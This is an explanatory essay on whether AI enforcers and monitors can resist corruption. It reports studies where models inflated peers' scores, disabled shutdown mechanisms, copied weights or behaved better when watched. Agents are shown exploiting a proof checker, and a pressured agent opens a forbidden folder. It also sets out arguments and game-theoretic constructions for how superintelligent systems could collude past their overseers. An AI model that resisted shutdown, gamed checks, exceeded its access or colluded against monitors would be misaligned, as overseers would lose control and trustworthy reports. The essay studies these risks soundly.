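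All eight models protected the peer some of the time by inflating its score, disabling the shutdown mechanism or copying its weights to another server. Some behaved better when they believed people were watching. The rates varied widely between models and tasks, reaching 99 per cent at the highest. Because models also make grading errors unrelated to protecting a peer, Potter and colleagues subtracted the rate at which the models inflated scores when no shutdown was at stake.

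The model knew the peer only from a written record of their past dealings. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up by the same team, explains that the record described 47 rounds of games in which players can cooperate or exploit each other. The record also gave the peer a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. Models protected cooperative peers most, but they protected even uncooperative ones to some extent.

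An enforcer that values another agent's escape will accept a smaller bribe to allow it. If its minimum bribe would otherwise be 80 but the escape is worth 50 to the enforcer, a bribe of 30 is enough. If the escape is worth more than 80, the agent needn't offer anything, and the enforcer's help isn't bribery.

Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Claude Haiku 4.5 often openly refused the task. It called the shutdown unethical and argued that the peer model deserved an appeal. An open refusal still obstructs the principal, but the principal can give the task to someone else. The principal can't do that if it doesn't know a score is false.

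It isn't clear why the models behave this way. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, quotes the researchers as suggesting that models may dislike harming other agents in general, or may feel "something resembling AI solidarity". An independent replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, tested this by replacing the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models tested protected the human about as much as the AI system. This makes AI solidarity a less likely explanation, and suggests that AI graders may also be too lenient when people's jobs depend on their scores.

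The replication confirmed that models protect their peers and favour cooperative ones, but not the size of the effect. Its results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original figures, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues also got different results when they retested Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, possibly because Google had changed the model, so the exact percentages may not hold for long.

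The wording of the instructions could also matter. Kahn reports that researchers at Google DeepMind traced earlier cases of models resisting their own shutdown largely to prompts that stressed the goal's importance. Without such language, the behaviour almost disappeared. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, says her team's prompts contained no such language. But they did tell the model that it could take its time and needed no permission to complete the task, which might encourage it to act on its own judgement. The follow-up includes a version without this text.

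Caution could explain some of the copied files. Deleting a model's weights may be irreversible, so a careful employee might make a copy first. To separate caution from concern for the peer, the follow-up includes a comparison in which the file is a customer database that the company says it no longer needs. Caution doesn't explain the inflated scores, since a low score destroys nothing by itself.

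The team also repeated the file tasks with commercial software for running AI agents, and Kahn reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro often saved the weights there too. In one of these runs, the model bent the company's rules to save its peer, then admitted this in its final report and cited their good relationship as the reason. In 16 runs, agents discovered that the supposed weights file was almost entirely zeros, from which they could have inferred that they were in a test, but the researchers saw no major change in behaviour.

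A company could remove some of the temptation by not telling the grader what will happen to a system that scores badly. This wouldn't help with a task such as deleting files, where the consequence is obvious.

### Does greater capability bring more corruption?

*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (S P and Kumaraguru, March 2026) reports simulations in which language models ran a government. Each agent played an institution, such as a treasury, a parliament or a court. The researchers used three structures, labelled communist, socialist and federal, which distributed power differently and weren't meant to represent real countries. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, read the transcripts and flagged corrupt conduct.

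S P and Kumaraguru conclude that corruption rises with model size within the Qwen family, and that a good structure can fail to protect against a sufficiently capable model. The table combines their results for the three structures. Core corruption means direct abuses such as bribery, extortion and fraud. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size.

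| Model | Runs with core corruption | Runs with severe core corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 24 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 28 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| GPT-5 mini | 14 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 of 30 | 5 of 30 |

Among the four Qwen models, corruption rises up to 4 billion parameters and then falls. All four are small by current standards, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is much more capable, did best. Developers train their models differently, so these results don't prove that capability reduces corruption, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that capability increases it. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* tested Qwen3.5 models of 2 to 397 billion parameters and found that the larger ones generally protected their peers less, though this trend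 was also uneven.

The number of runs is also small, at only eight to 12 per model under each structure. GPT-5 mini showed core corruption in 75 per cent of runs under the communist structure and 30 per cent under the socialist one. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are 35 to 97 per cent and 7 to 65 per cent, so even this large difference could be chance. The claim that structure matters more than the choice of model is therefore tentative too.

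S P and Kumaraguru compared the AI judge's verdicts with people's on 200 passages. People agreed with 82 per cent of the judge's flags, and the judge found 74 per cent of the passages that people considered corrupt. The researchers infer that the corruption rates they report are, if anything, slightly too low. That may be true of passages, but a whole run counted as corrupt if the judge flagged even one passage, and the average run had about 150. If the judge wrongly flagged one in 200 honest passages, more than half of all entirely honest runs would count as corrupt.

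The judge may also have confused what the agents did with what they described. One of the study's examples of bribery is a passage about black-market fuel gangs bribing transport officers, which could be an event in the story rather than something an agent did. A small model that tends to write lurid stories would then look more corrupt than it is. The simulations are a reason to test models before giving them official powers, but they are weak evidence about which models to trust.

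### Arguments, favours and the example of others

*Who Audits the Auditors?* found in a small trial that AI monitors were sometimes persuaded to give approval by the systems they were checking, without new evidence. Direct pressure can also backfire. Laurmaa's *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* describes a test published in October 2026 by Check Point, a security company that sells controls for AI agents.

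In a Check Point test, an AI agent on a finance team had to write a report that required a file from a forbidden folder. The right response was to say it was blocked and ask for help. Before each step, the agent read scripted messages from ten teammates. The table shows how often it opened the folder. The starting rates differ because Check Point ran the test in separate series.

| What teammates did | Without this pressure | With it |
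|---|---|---|
| Insisted that the restriction no longer applied | 33% | 11% |
| Argued that the benefits outweighed the cost | 33% | 9% |
| Asked the agent to return a favour | 33% | 17% |
| One agreed to obey, then opened the folder | 33% | 48% |
| Four did the same | 44% | 74% |
| Eight did the same | 44% | 98% |

Laurmaa suggests that a change of mind looks like new information. If eight colleagues refuse to open a folder and then all open it, an observer could reasonably suspect that the restriction has been lifted. The agent explained only about a tenth of its violations, but when it did, it cited an unverified message that the restriction no longer applied. It may therefore have wrongly inferred from its teammates' conduct that the folder was now open to them, rather than simply copied them. The invented supporters in the AISI incident made Demir doubt his own findings through much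 the same reasoning.

This is only indirect evidence about AI wardens, because the agent was following a rule rather than enforcing one on others. Check Point had tuned the scenario so that the agent would break the rule about half the time, which made it unusually easy to sway. The arguments were scripted, and a capable agent that adapted its case to a particular warden might be more persuasive. Check Point has a commercial interest in showing that AI agents need outside controls, although the finding that arguments backfired does little to help its sales.

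The request to return a favour failed much as it had with Cahyono's GPT-6-Luna agents. But in the peer-preservation tests, a record of past cooperation increased protection even though the peer asked for nothing. Perhaps models treat a request for a favour as pressure but are less guarded against a good relationship. The experiments used different models and tasks, so this is only a guess. If it is right, an agent trying to corrupt an AI warden might do better to cooperate with it for weeks than to make it an offer. Richard Matt used a similar approach with Joyce Mitchell at Clinton prison.

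A teammate's influence on an agent is hard to trace afterwards. In more than 400 violations that followed a teammate's change of mind, Check Point's agent never mentioned a teammate as a reason. A principal that reads only a warden's explanations could easily miss the cause, so it should also keep a record of every message the warden read before it acted.

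## Enforcers that cannot understand an offer

Colleagues' messages and records of past cooperation swayed several of the AI systems in those experiments. A principal could try to avoid this by building an enforcer that can't understand such messages or records. Nobody can bribe a smoke alarm, because it can't understand an offer, but it also can't tell a house fire from burnt toast. An enforcer that limited may not understand enough to do its job.

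### The behaviorist genie

Yudkowsky worked out a version of this idea in *Behaviorist genie*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers AI safety. He uses "genie" for an AI system that carries out limited tasks on request and has no broad aims of its own. He defines a behaviorist genie as one whose design keeps it from modelling minds in more detail than an approved set of models allows.

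Such a system could know a great deal about materials and machines, and might design a better bridge than any engineer, but its model of people would be crude. It might have a somewhat better model of what the programmers want, as long as that model wasn't good enough to manipulate them.

The restriction should reduce several dangers. A system that can't model its programmers in detail can't work out how to manipulate them. It is also less likely to commit what Yudkowsky calls mindcrime, simulating a person so closely that the simulation is conscious and can suffer. It would be somewhat less able to improve itself, and it would not try to predict what superintelligent systems elsewhere in the universe might do.

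Yudkowsky proposed the genie as a safer tool rather than as an enforcer, but the same restriction on modeling other minds would protect an enforcer from most bribes and threats. To accept a bribe, an enforcer has to expect someone to reward it later for ignoring a violation now. Both that expectation and belief in a threat require a model of the other party.

The restriction gives much less protection against persuasion, and might make it easier. An inspector who knows nothing about minds has no reason to suspect that a builder's certificate is forged, because they can't imagine why someone might lie. Such an enforcer could have measured the dust from Gujarat's chimneys, but not guessed that auditors were inventing readings to please the plants that paid them.

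According to Arbital, the restriction would also rule out several obvious ways for the genie to learn what people value, even when it only needs to know this to carry out an order as they meant it. Its makers would still have to solve most of the other problems of controlling a powerful AI.

It isn't clear that anyone could build such an enforcer. The design needs a reliable way to detect whenever the system tries to model a human, or anything that humans partly affect. That includes traffic, prices, building sites and nearly everything else an enforcer inspects. A system that can rewrite itself would also have to keep the restriction through every rewrite. Alternatively, the makers could use a fixed, well-understood program and have people approve each new subject before the program models it. If the program sent one request a second to model some new aspect of human behaviour, they would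 have to check more than 80,000 requests a day.

A critic replying on the same page thinks the idea is too improbable to deserve much attention yet. The critic would be shocked if people gave up so much usefulness for safety, and also finds it hard to imagine an AI system that its makers can more or less control until it starts thinking about people. In the critic's view, a fault like that would suggest something deeply wrong with the system, which would probably cause trouble in another way.

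The complaint about usefulness is weaker for an enforcer with one narrow job than for a general-purpose system, since people already accept the limits of smoke alarms and speed cameras. The complaint about hidden faults is harder to answer. An enforcer that takes no bribes only because it can't understand an offer may start taking them as soon as an agent finds a simpler way to express the offer.

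### Threats that nobody receives

Schelling observed that a threat can't influence somebody who doesn't receive it. A time lock protects a cashier because he can't do what a robber demands, and being unable to hear the robber would also protect him because he wouldn't learn what the demand was. In both cases, the robber has to know about the obstacle beforehand, or he may shoot the cashier for refusing.

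Blocking messages doesn't help if the target can work out the threat for itself. The best-known example is Roko's basilisk, an idea that a user called Roko posted in July 2010 on LessWrong, a web forum that Yudkowsky had founded. Roko suggested that a future superintelligent AI system, though otherwise benevolent, might punish people who knew it could exist but didn't work to create it. The supposed threat applies only to people who have thought about it, because fear of the system can't have influenced anyone else.

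One objection is that the system, once it exists, gains nothing by punishing people for what they did in the past. Roko's reply drew on Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. Roughly, an agent that follows this theory considers that others may have predicted its choice and acted on the prediction. If people in 2010 could foresee that the system would punish them, some might help to build it, and the system would then have a reason to be the kind that punishes.

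Yudkowsky rejected the argument, replying that a friendly superintelligence would have no incentive to carry out the punishment, and that this kind of blackmail requires knowledge about the future system that humans don't have. But Roko had mentioned somebody having nightmares about the idea, and Yudkowsky worried that some variant of it might work. He deleted the post and banned the subject from the forum for five years, which made the post much better known.

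Even if the argument were sound, someone who understands the threat but would never act on it would be protected, as an ignorant person would be, because the system would gain nothing by punishing him. Other forum users imagined a rival AI system built to prevent the basilisk, which suggests that a person who tries to obey every threat he can imagine will soon find two that conflict.

An AI warden that could predict other systems in detail might in principle face a threat of this kind without receiving any message. This is presumably one reason the behaviorist genie isn't supposed to model distant superintelligences. Arbital treats this restriction as easier to apply than the one on modelling humans. There are no visible aliens, so leaving them out shouldn't distort the rest of the system's picture of the world.

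### How much should an enforcer understand?

A toy model can show what ignorance costs. Its numbers are purely illustrative. Let *u* be the enforcer's understanding, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. The enforcer detects a violation with probability *u*, and the agent then corrupts it with probability 0.6*u*². Squaring *u* builds in the assumption that offers are harder to understand than violations, so that corruption is rare at first and rises quickly as *u* approaches 1. The share of violations that the enforcer both detects and acts on is

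*u*(1 − 0.6*u*²).

At *u* = 0.5, the enforcer misses half the violations and lets through 15 per cent of those it sees, so it acts on about 43 per cent of all violations. That share peaks at almost 50 per cent when *u* = 0.75. With complete understanding, the enforcer sees every violation but gives way 60 per cent of the time, so the share falls to 40 per cent. The principal would therefore do better with an enforcer that misses a quarter of the violations than with one that sees them all.

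This depends heavily on the figure of 0.6 for the chance, *k*, that an enforcer with complete understanding gives way. If *k* is more than one third, the best level of understanding is 1/√(3*k*), which is less than complete. Otherwise, the principal should want an enforcer that understands as much as possible.

| Chance that an enforcer with full understanding gives way (*k*) | Best level of understanding | Enforcement at that level | Enforcement with full understanding |
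|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Ignorance helps a lot only when the enforcer would otherwise be very corrupt. Even then, making the enforcer more honest usually helps more. If back-checks and better pay cut *k* from 0.6 to 0.3, an enforcer with full understanding acts on 70% of violations, compared with at most 50% if the principal relies on ignorance alone.

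The result also depends on the assumption that offers are harder to understand than violations. If the chance of corruption rose in direct proportion to understanding, and still reached 0.6, the best enforcer would act on 0.42 of violations, hardly more than the 0.40 of one with full understanding. If offers were easier to understand than violations, so that the chance was 0.6√*u*, understanding less would not help at all. This may often be the realistic case, since most people would recognise a banknote folded into a driving licence as a bribe long before they could find a weak beam in a structural drawing.

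The model also assumes that agents don't know what the enforcer can't see. Suppose some do, and commit only violations that it will miss. An enforcer with full understanding has no blind spots, so its result stays at 0.40. The result for the best limited enforcer drops below 0.40 once about one violator in five knows its blind spots, and violators can tell one another about them.

### A proof checker that nobody could bribe

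In a Google DeepMind study from September 2026, AI agents learned of a blind spot from one another. The researchers asked 100 agents, all running on the model Gemini 3.1 Pro, to prove 71 mathematical statements in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the agents could post on a public board, send private messages and study a shared library of accepted proofs. Their instructions forbade cheating. An automatic checker accepted or rejected each proof, and an accepted proof closed that problem to all other agents.

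No agent could have bribed, threatened or flattered the checker, which ran a few simple tests on each submission. But these tests couldn't fully establish whether a proof proved the statement the researchers had in mind.

The agents solved 37 problems honestly in just under an hour, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. Then one agent found a weakness in the checker. Others learned about it from the shared library and messages, and within about 27 minutes the checker had accepted false solutions to all 34 remaining problems.

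About 9 per cent of the agents exploited the weakness readily, and another 5 per cent did so after first following the rules. One agent decided that the warning in its instructions was "a bluff" after it saw others cheat without consequences. Honest agents were also running out of problems to solve, because the cheats were closing them so fast.

Another 24 per cent of the agents raised the alarm without being asked. One looked through the library after losing a difficult problem, warned others and filed bug reports, then stopped work until somebody restored the system's integrity. Another confirmed the weakness with its own test, refused to exploit the weakness, reported it and left. Some demanded that the organisers take credit away from the cheats and reopen the problems.

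None of this stopped the cheating. The agents couldn't remove a false proof, block another agent or impose a penalty, and nobody was reading their complaints during the run. The checker was the only enforcer with any power, and it understood less than the agents it checked.

Giving the agents that power might have helped, but they would not have been ideal enforcers. Of the 38 per cent that knew about the weakness, more than a third used it. The other 62 per cent never noticed the cheating. The agents that complained had been losing problems to the cheats, so they had a selfish reason to object as well as a principled one.

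AI agents can abuse the power to report others. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that were promoting products and could report one another for breaking rules. Some wrote in their reasoning that they would report a rival because "it's always good to eliminate competition". If a report automatically led to a penalty, an agent could use reports to get its rivals penalized. AI checkers may also collude, as in the code-checking game.

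The Next Web describes the DeepMind study as a case study rather than a benchmark. The same behaviour appeared in independent runs, so it wasn't a fluke, but the percentages may not apply to other tasks or models. One agent guessed that the researchers had planted the problems to test whether it would cheat, so some of the good behaviour may have come from agents that thought they were being tested.

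The case is weaker evidence against the behaviorist genie than it first appears. The checker failed because it understood too little mathematics, and it would not have needed a better understanding of minds to avoid the failure. According to Kumari, several agents suggested comparing each finished theorem with the intended one in an isolated environment. A checker that did this would be much harder to fool, and it would still be as hard to bribe as the original.

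The researchers doubt that repairing the checker would be enough, because agents that look for weaknesses are fast and persistent. They may be right about most rules. Mathematics is unusual because people can state exactly what counts as a proof. A rule against fraud or harassment refers to what somebody knew or intended, so an enforcer that can't represent intentions can't apply it.

The library and the private messages spread the cheating, but they also let honest agents discover it and warn others. Closing the library would probably have slowed the cheats, but the agents that found the false proofs would not have seen them. The researchers therefore argue for channels that people can monitor and audit instead of cutting the agents off from one another.

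### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet, responsible for public procurement. BitDegree's *Albania Fights Corruption with AI Cabinet Member 'Diella'* reports his claim that it would be immune to bribery, pressure and favouritism. In a video message to parliament, the avatar said it had no personal ambitions or interests.

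Diella runs on a language model, so it can presumably understand an offer. Its supposed immunity rests on having no use for what is offered, which makes it a test of an indifferent enforcer rather than an ignorant one. If it worked as Rama promised, anyone who wanted to corrupt a tender would have to persuade the system with false information or approach the people who control it.

Diella has done much less in procurement than the announcement suggested. It began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. A year later it was still mainly helping people apply for those services, according to Antena 3's *Albania a creat un „ministru AI” anticorupție*, which relays a New York Times report. That may have reduced corruption, since Albanians used to bribe officials for quick documents and appointments, and people who apply online don't meet an official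 they could pay.

Charter97 (2026) mentions a December 2025 analysis in which experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations credited Diella with making procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. This is hard to reconcile with the other reports. In August 2026, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) noted that the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

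The government presented a new, centralised procurement system in November 2026. According to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*, Diella will keep a virtual file on each business so that bidders no longer have to gather the same documents for every tender, and AI will help analyse risks and prepare paperwork. A second AI system, Gjoni, will work on particular procurement processes.

People will continue to make the decisions, according to the government's own account, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* (2026). This is a sensible precaution, and S P and Kumaraguru, who simulated governments run by AI agents, also recommend human oversight of important actions. But bidders can still bribe or threaten the people who decide, so the new system can't be immune to corruption in the way Rama first claimed.

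Diella also has less legal standing than its title suggests. Thirty-nine members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down parts of the presidential decrees behind the appointment. The court rejected the request in October 2026, with two judges dissenting, and published its reasons the following month. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that the court described Diella as a tool for processing data in procurement, not a minister in the legal sense. The appointment remains in force, according to Tv Klan's *Gjykata Kushtetuese publikon vendimin e arsyetuar për ministren virtuale “Diella* (2026).

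The court added that the rules on eligibility and incompatible offices don't apply to Diella, because it is a program, not a person. A court couldn't fine or imprison it either, so any penalty for a corrupt tender would have to fall on the people behind the system. A decree of September 2025 made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running Diella.

### Who controls the machine?

The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built Diella and answers to the prime minister. In December 2025 its director and deputy director were placed under house arrest. Prosecutors suspect them of helping a criminal group win rigged tenders, and allege that agency officials took kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. The authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property and money linked to the alleged scheme.

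By August 2026 prosecutors had charged the two officials and two owners of technology companies but had not indicted anyone, according to IntelliNews's summary of an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of journalists. *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (Tirana Times, 2026) reports that the criminal investigation widened later that month with the arrest of a businessman. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

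The affair suggests that the people who run an incorruptible machine may be no harder to corrupt than the officials it replaces. But it doesn't prove that corruption moves from officials to whoever controls the machine, because the contract to develop Diella isn't among the suspect tenders, nobody has accused the officials involved of tampering with the system, and Diella hasn't yet taken over the decisions that bidders used to pay for.

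They may also be worth much more to a briber. Suppose a bidder would pay 50,000 to win a rigged tender, and the state discovers one corrupt deal in five. By the formula used for Gujarat's auditors, an official who decides one tender will refuse only if he stands to lose at least 200,000. A technician who could tilt the software in 100 such tenders might be offered 5 million, and would have to stand to lose 20 million. If the state discovered nine deals in ten, about 560,000 would be enough. A government that replaces many officials with one machine must therefore keep a much closer watch on the few people who can alter it.

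Kayser-Bril, in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, fears that the machine would make corruption harder to detect. If nobody can audit the system, someone could change its code or feed it misleading training data to favour chosen bidders without leaving a trace. The government might do this itself, which makes the problem worse than ordinary bribery. An enforcer that can't be bribed is little use to the public if its principal wants the tender rigged.

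Software does have one advantage over a committee of officials, who would remember their first decision if asked to judge the same bids again. An independent auditor with a copy of the system could swap the companies' names, rerun the bids and see whether the winner changed. The auditor would need proof that the copy matched the system in use, and the test could miss a hidden preference that depended on some detail other than the name.

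Rama has promised a simpler safeguard, which is to let losing bidders check the process by hand. In Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he predicts that they will want to check every page, and says they will be able to. Bidders have a strong reason to look for errors that lost them a contract, so this could be a useful check even on people who control the software.

Appeals work as a check on tenders only if bidders are free to make them. Prosecutors suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped and threatened with death in 2025 to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. Replacing the officials who judge bids with software would not protect a bidder in his position. If the software were hard to corrupt, criminals would have more reason to threaten the people who could challenge its results.

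## Superintelligent systems set to police one another

The proof checker in the DeepMind study failed because the agents understood more than it did. An AI system far more capable than any person might get past human inspectors in the same way. A principal could respond by making the enforcer as capable as the agent, but the two might then make deals that no human would notice. Nobody has a superintelligent system to test, so the debate rests mostly on argument, along with some theorems and simulations involving very simple programs.

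### Why the enforcer might have to be superhuman

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the proposal in the seventh essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He worries mainly about "superhuman strategies", ways of seizing power that people couldn't have thought of, or can't recognise while an AI system is using them. Human guards can't reliably block such strategies in advance or catch them in progress, so he expects that anyone who wants to restrain a superintelligent agent by controlling its surroundings will need superhuman help.

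Checking only some of the agent's actions may not be enough either. If overseers inspect one action in ten at random, an agent that needs three actions to escape has a 73 per cent chance of avoiding inspection. Inspecting every action doesn't help if the agent finishes before the overseers can respond.

The help needn't come from another superintelligent agent. Carlsmith distinguishes between trusted labour, which people and AI systems too weak to scheme can provide, and untrusted labour, such as the work of another copy of the system being overseen. Developers might combine many trusted systems into an overseer that is more capable than any one of them. He thinks oversight could achieve a lot if that works. If it doesn't, and the overseer might side with the agent, he calls the attempt "an extremely dicey game". A superintelligent agent may have superhuman ways to collude as well as to escape.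 To block them, the principal would need trusted superhuman help, which it lacked in the first place.

Developers can test an enforcer by planting bad outputs and seeing whether it reports them, though a corrupt enforcer will pass if it can tell the planted outputs from real ones. Carlsmith thinks such measures could still make collusion harder, perhaps by forcing agent and enforcer to coordinate without communicating and to succeed at the first attempt, but he wouldn't rely on them. He is most hopeful about controlling earlier, weaker systems, and thinks developers will probably need a mature science of shaping AI motives before they build a full superintelligence.

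### Yudkowsky and Drexler on collusion

In *AGI Ruin*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines 20 superintelligences with different aims living alongside humanity. He argues that they would naturally cooperate with one another but not with people, because people can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. He therefore thinks any group of sufficiently intelligent agents could probably act as a single agent, even if people had set them against each other.

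In his example, one system designs microscopic machines and another checks the designs. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker secretly wants to fill it with paperclips. Even without knowing what the checker wants, the designer can commit to giving half the universe to any checker that lets its designs through. A checker that can verify this commitment has a reason to approve them.

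Yudkowsky also gives a simpler version, in which the designer hides code for a new superintelligence inside the design. A superhuman checker can see that this new system will divide the universe between the designer and the checker. Because the reward is built into the design, the checker needn't trust the designer to deliver it later. The designer doesn't need the checker to report back either, because it can see whether people build the machines.

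Giving the two systems different aims doesn't prevent this deal, since a system that wants staples and one that wants paperclips would both rather have half the universe than none of it. To prevent it, their aims would have to be directly opposed. If one system wanted as many paperclips as possible and the other as few as possible, every gain for one would be a loss for the other, so they would have nothing to trade.

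Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues that designers can readily prevent collusion because it depends on conditions they can control. He made this case in a 2019 technical report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, and repeats it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, where he dates the idea to about 1990.

| | Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|---|
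| Number of systems | Only a few need to take part | Many need to take part |
| Refusals | The plan survives a refusal | One refusal ruins the plan |
| Similarity | Systems share histories and aims | Histories differ and aims conflict |
| Communication | Any two systems can communicate | Information flows through a few limited channels |
| Repetition | Systems decide repeatedly and see one another's choices | Each decides once and sees little |
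| Shared knowledge | All of them know these conditions | They know little about their situation |

Drexler thinks ordinary good engineering already favours the right-hand column. Developers who want reliable answers have reason to let several different systems compete to propose solutions and others to find faults. A fixed model that starts each problem with no memory of earlier ones has no history with other systems on which to build a relationship. In his preferred design, people choose between plans that AI systems have proposed and criticised, narrow AI agents carry out the steps, and other systems monitor the work. The arrangement could perform at a superintelligent level without containing a superintelligent agent.

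Neither Yudkowsky nor Drexler has proved his case. Yudkowsky's argument depends on systems that have far-reaching aims, can verify one another's commitments and expect to win if they join forces. Drexler's depends on designers who can control what the systems learn about one another, narrow systems that are good enough for the work, and a principal that can tell when an accusation is true and act on it. Drexler claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so an arrangement that fails doesn't refute him.

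Much depends on whether the checkers would decide independently. Suppose there are 20 checkers, each with a 90 per cent chance of joining a plot that any one of them could ruin. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all of them join is only 12 per cent. If they all follow the same reasoning to the same conclusion, the chance is still 90 per cent and the extra checkers add nothing. Current language models have already excused one another's rule-breaking without an elaborate bargain, so a designer can't assume independence.

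A principal can also reward systems that expose others. Carlsmith suggests offering payment or amnesty to an AI system that reports collusion or misconduct, and looking for reports backed by evidence that people can verify independently. Rewarding reports without such evidence would tempt systems to frame their rivals. But the more sophisticated the plot, the harder it may be for people to verify the evidence.

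### A deal that enforces itself

Moshe Tennenholtz introduced a simple model of verifiable commitments in 2004. Each party submits a program to act on its behalf, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) explains that the programs are in program equilibrium if neither party could do better by submitting a different program while the other party kept the same one.

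Suppose a violation is worth 100 to an agent, which has promised the enforcer a bribe of 40. The enforcer earns 10 for reporting the violation. The two act at the same moment, so neither can see the other's choice first. The table lists the agent's payoff first, then the enforcer's.

| | Enforcer lets the violation pass | Enforcer reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent pays | 60, 40 | −40, 50 |
| Agent doesn't pay | 100, 0 | 0, 10 |

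The agent gains 40 by not paying and the enforcer gains 10 by reporting, whatever the other does. If each acts in its own interest, the agent doesn't pay, the enforcer reports, and they end up with 0 and 10, although both would prefer 60 and 40. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose both parties submit the same program. It keeps the deal if the other program's text is identical to its own. Otherwise, it refuses to pay if it acts for the agent and reports the violation if it acts for the enforcer. The texts match, so the agent pays and the enforcer doesn't report the violation. If the agent had submitted a program that never pays, the texts would have differed, the enforcer would have reported the violation, and the agent would have got 0 instead of 60. An enforcer that tried to cheat would have got no bribe and ended up with at most 10 instead of 40. Neither party gains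 by cheating, so the deal holds without a court or trust. This is a theorem, and a reader can check it from the table.

Requiring identical text makes the deal fragile, since an extra space would break it. Analysing what a different program will do is also hard in practice. In a 2013 tournament for programs that could read each other's code, the top finishers ignored their opponents' code, according to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026).

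A program can also rely on proof instead of matching text. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study one such program, DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". It searches for a proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will keep the deal, and keeps it too only if it finds one. Two copies of DupocBot seem stuck, because each needs proof of what the other will do, which depends on what the other can prove.

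A result in logic called Löb's theorem gets them out of the circle. Roughly, the argument runs as follows:

1. If a short enough proof existed that both programs will keep the deal, both would find it and keep the deal.
2. The programs' proof system can therefore prove that *if* the statement "both will keep the deal" is provable, it is true.
3. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself.
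4. The proof therefore exists, and if the length limit is generous enough, both programs find it and keep the deal.

Andrew Critch and colleagues proved this result in 2022, and Duclaux and colleagues have since checked it by computer. They also prove that nobody can cheat DupocBot, because its proof system proves only true statements. By contrast, a program that keeps the deal unless it can prove the other program will cheat loses to DupocBot.

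### An enforcer that can prove it refuses

A readable enforcer can also show that it will refuse every deal. Suppose its program always reports the violation. An agent that reads this program can do no better than keep its money and get 0, so if an attempt costs anything, it has no reason to try. Duclaux and colleagues prove that any outcome of the original game in which neither party could gain by changing its action is also an equilibrium between programs that read each other. So honest reporting remains possible, although readability also makes a corrupt equilibrium possible.

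The outcome depends largely on who chooses the enforcer's program. An enforcer that chooses its own program would prefer the deal, which gives it 40 instead of 10. A principal gains nothing from the bribe and would choose a program that always reports, but must then prevent the enforcer from replacing that program.

An enforcer's refusal is easiest to prove when its program is simple. Some enforcers would search for a good reason to make an exception, and report if they found none. Duclaux and colleagues show that a proof that such a search has failed can be longer than the search allowed for. In some of their pairings, the outcome depends on an unsolved problem in logic. A useful enforcer also has to judge what counts as a violation, so its principal would have to prove that no offer could affect that judgement.

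Nobody can yet prove that a large neural network will refuse a bribe, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers instead of readable rules. The same limitation makes corrupt deals harder, since a system offering a bribe probably can't prove that it will pay.

Duclaux and colleagues also simulated eight simple programs with limited information about each other, playing a symmetrical prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation stood for collusion. Each program received a signal about which of the eight it faced, and cooperated only if it assigned a high enough probability to facing a program with which it would cooperate. A transparency level of 0 meant that the signal carried no information, and 1 meant that it identified the other program exactly.

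Full cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. When programs required 80 per cent confidence and the signals reflected behaviour, there was no cooperation in equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it as the more successful programs became more common. When programs required 50 per cent confidence, the threshold was 0.14, or 0.07 if the signals reflected similarities in code. Programs that required certainty cooperated fully only at a transparency of 1.

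These thresholds come from a tiny collection of programs, so they are weak evidence of where the threshold would lie for real AI systems. A related theorem with broader implications shows that if both parties can always change their behaviour without the other noticing, reading each other's programs can't support any deal that wasn't already stable. Tests on sample inputs, for example, can't guarantee how a system will behave on other inputs.

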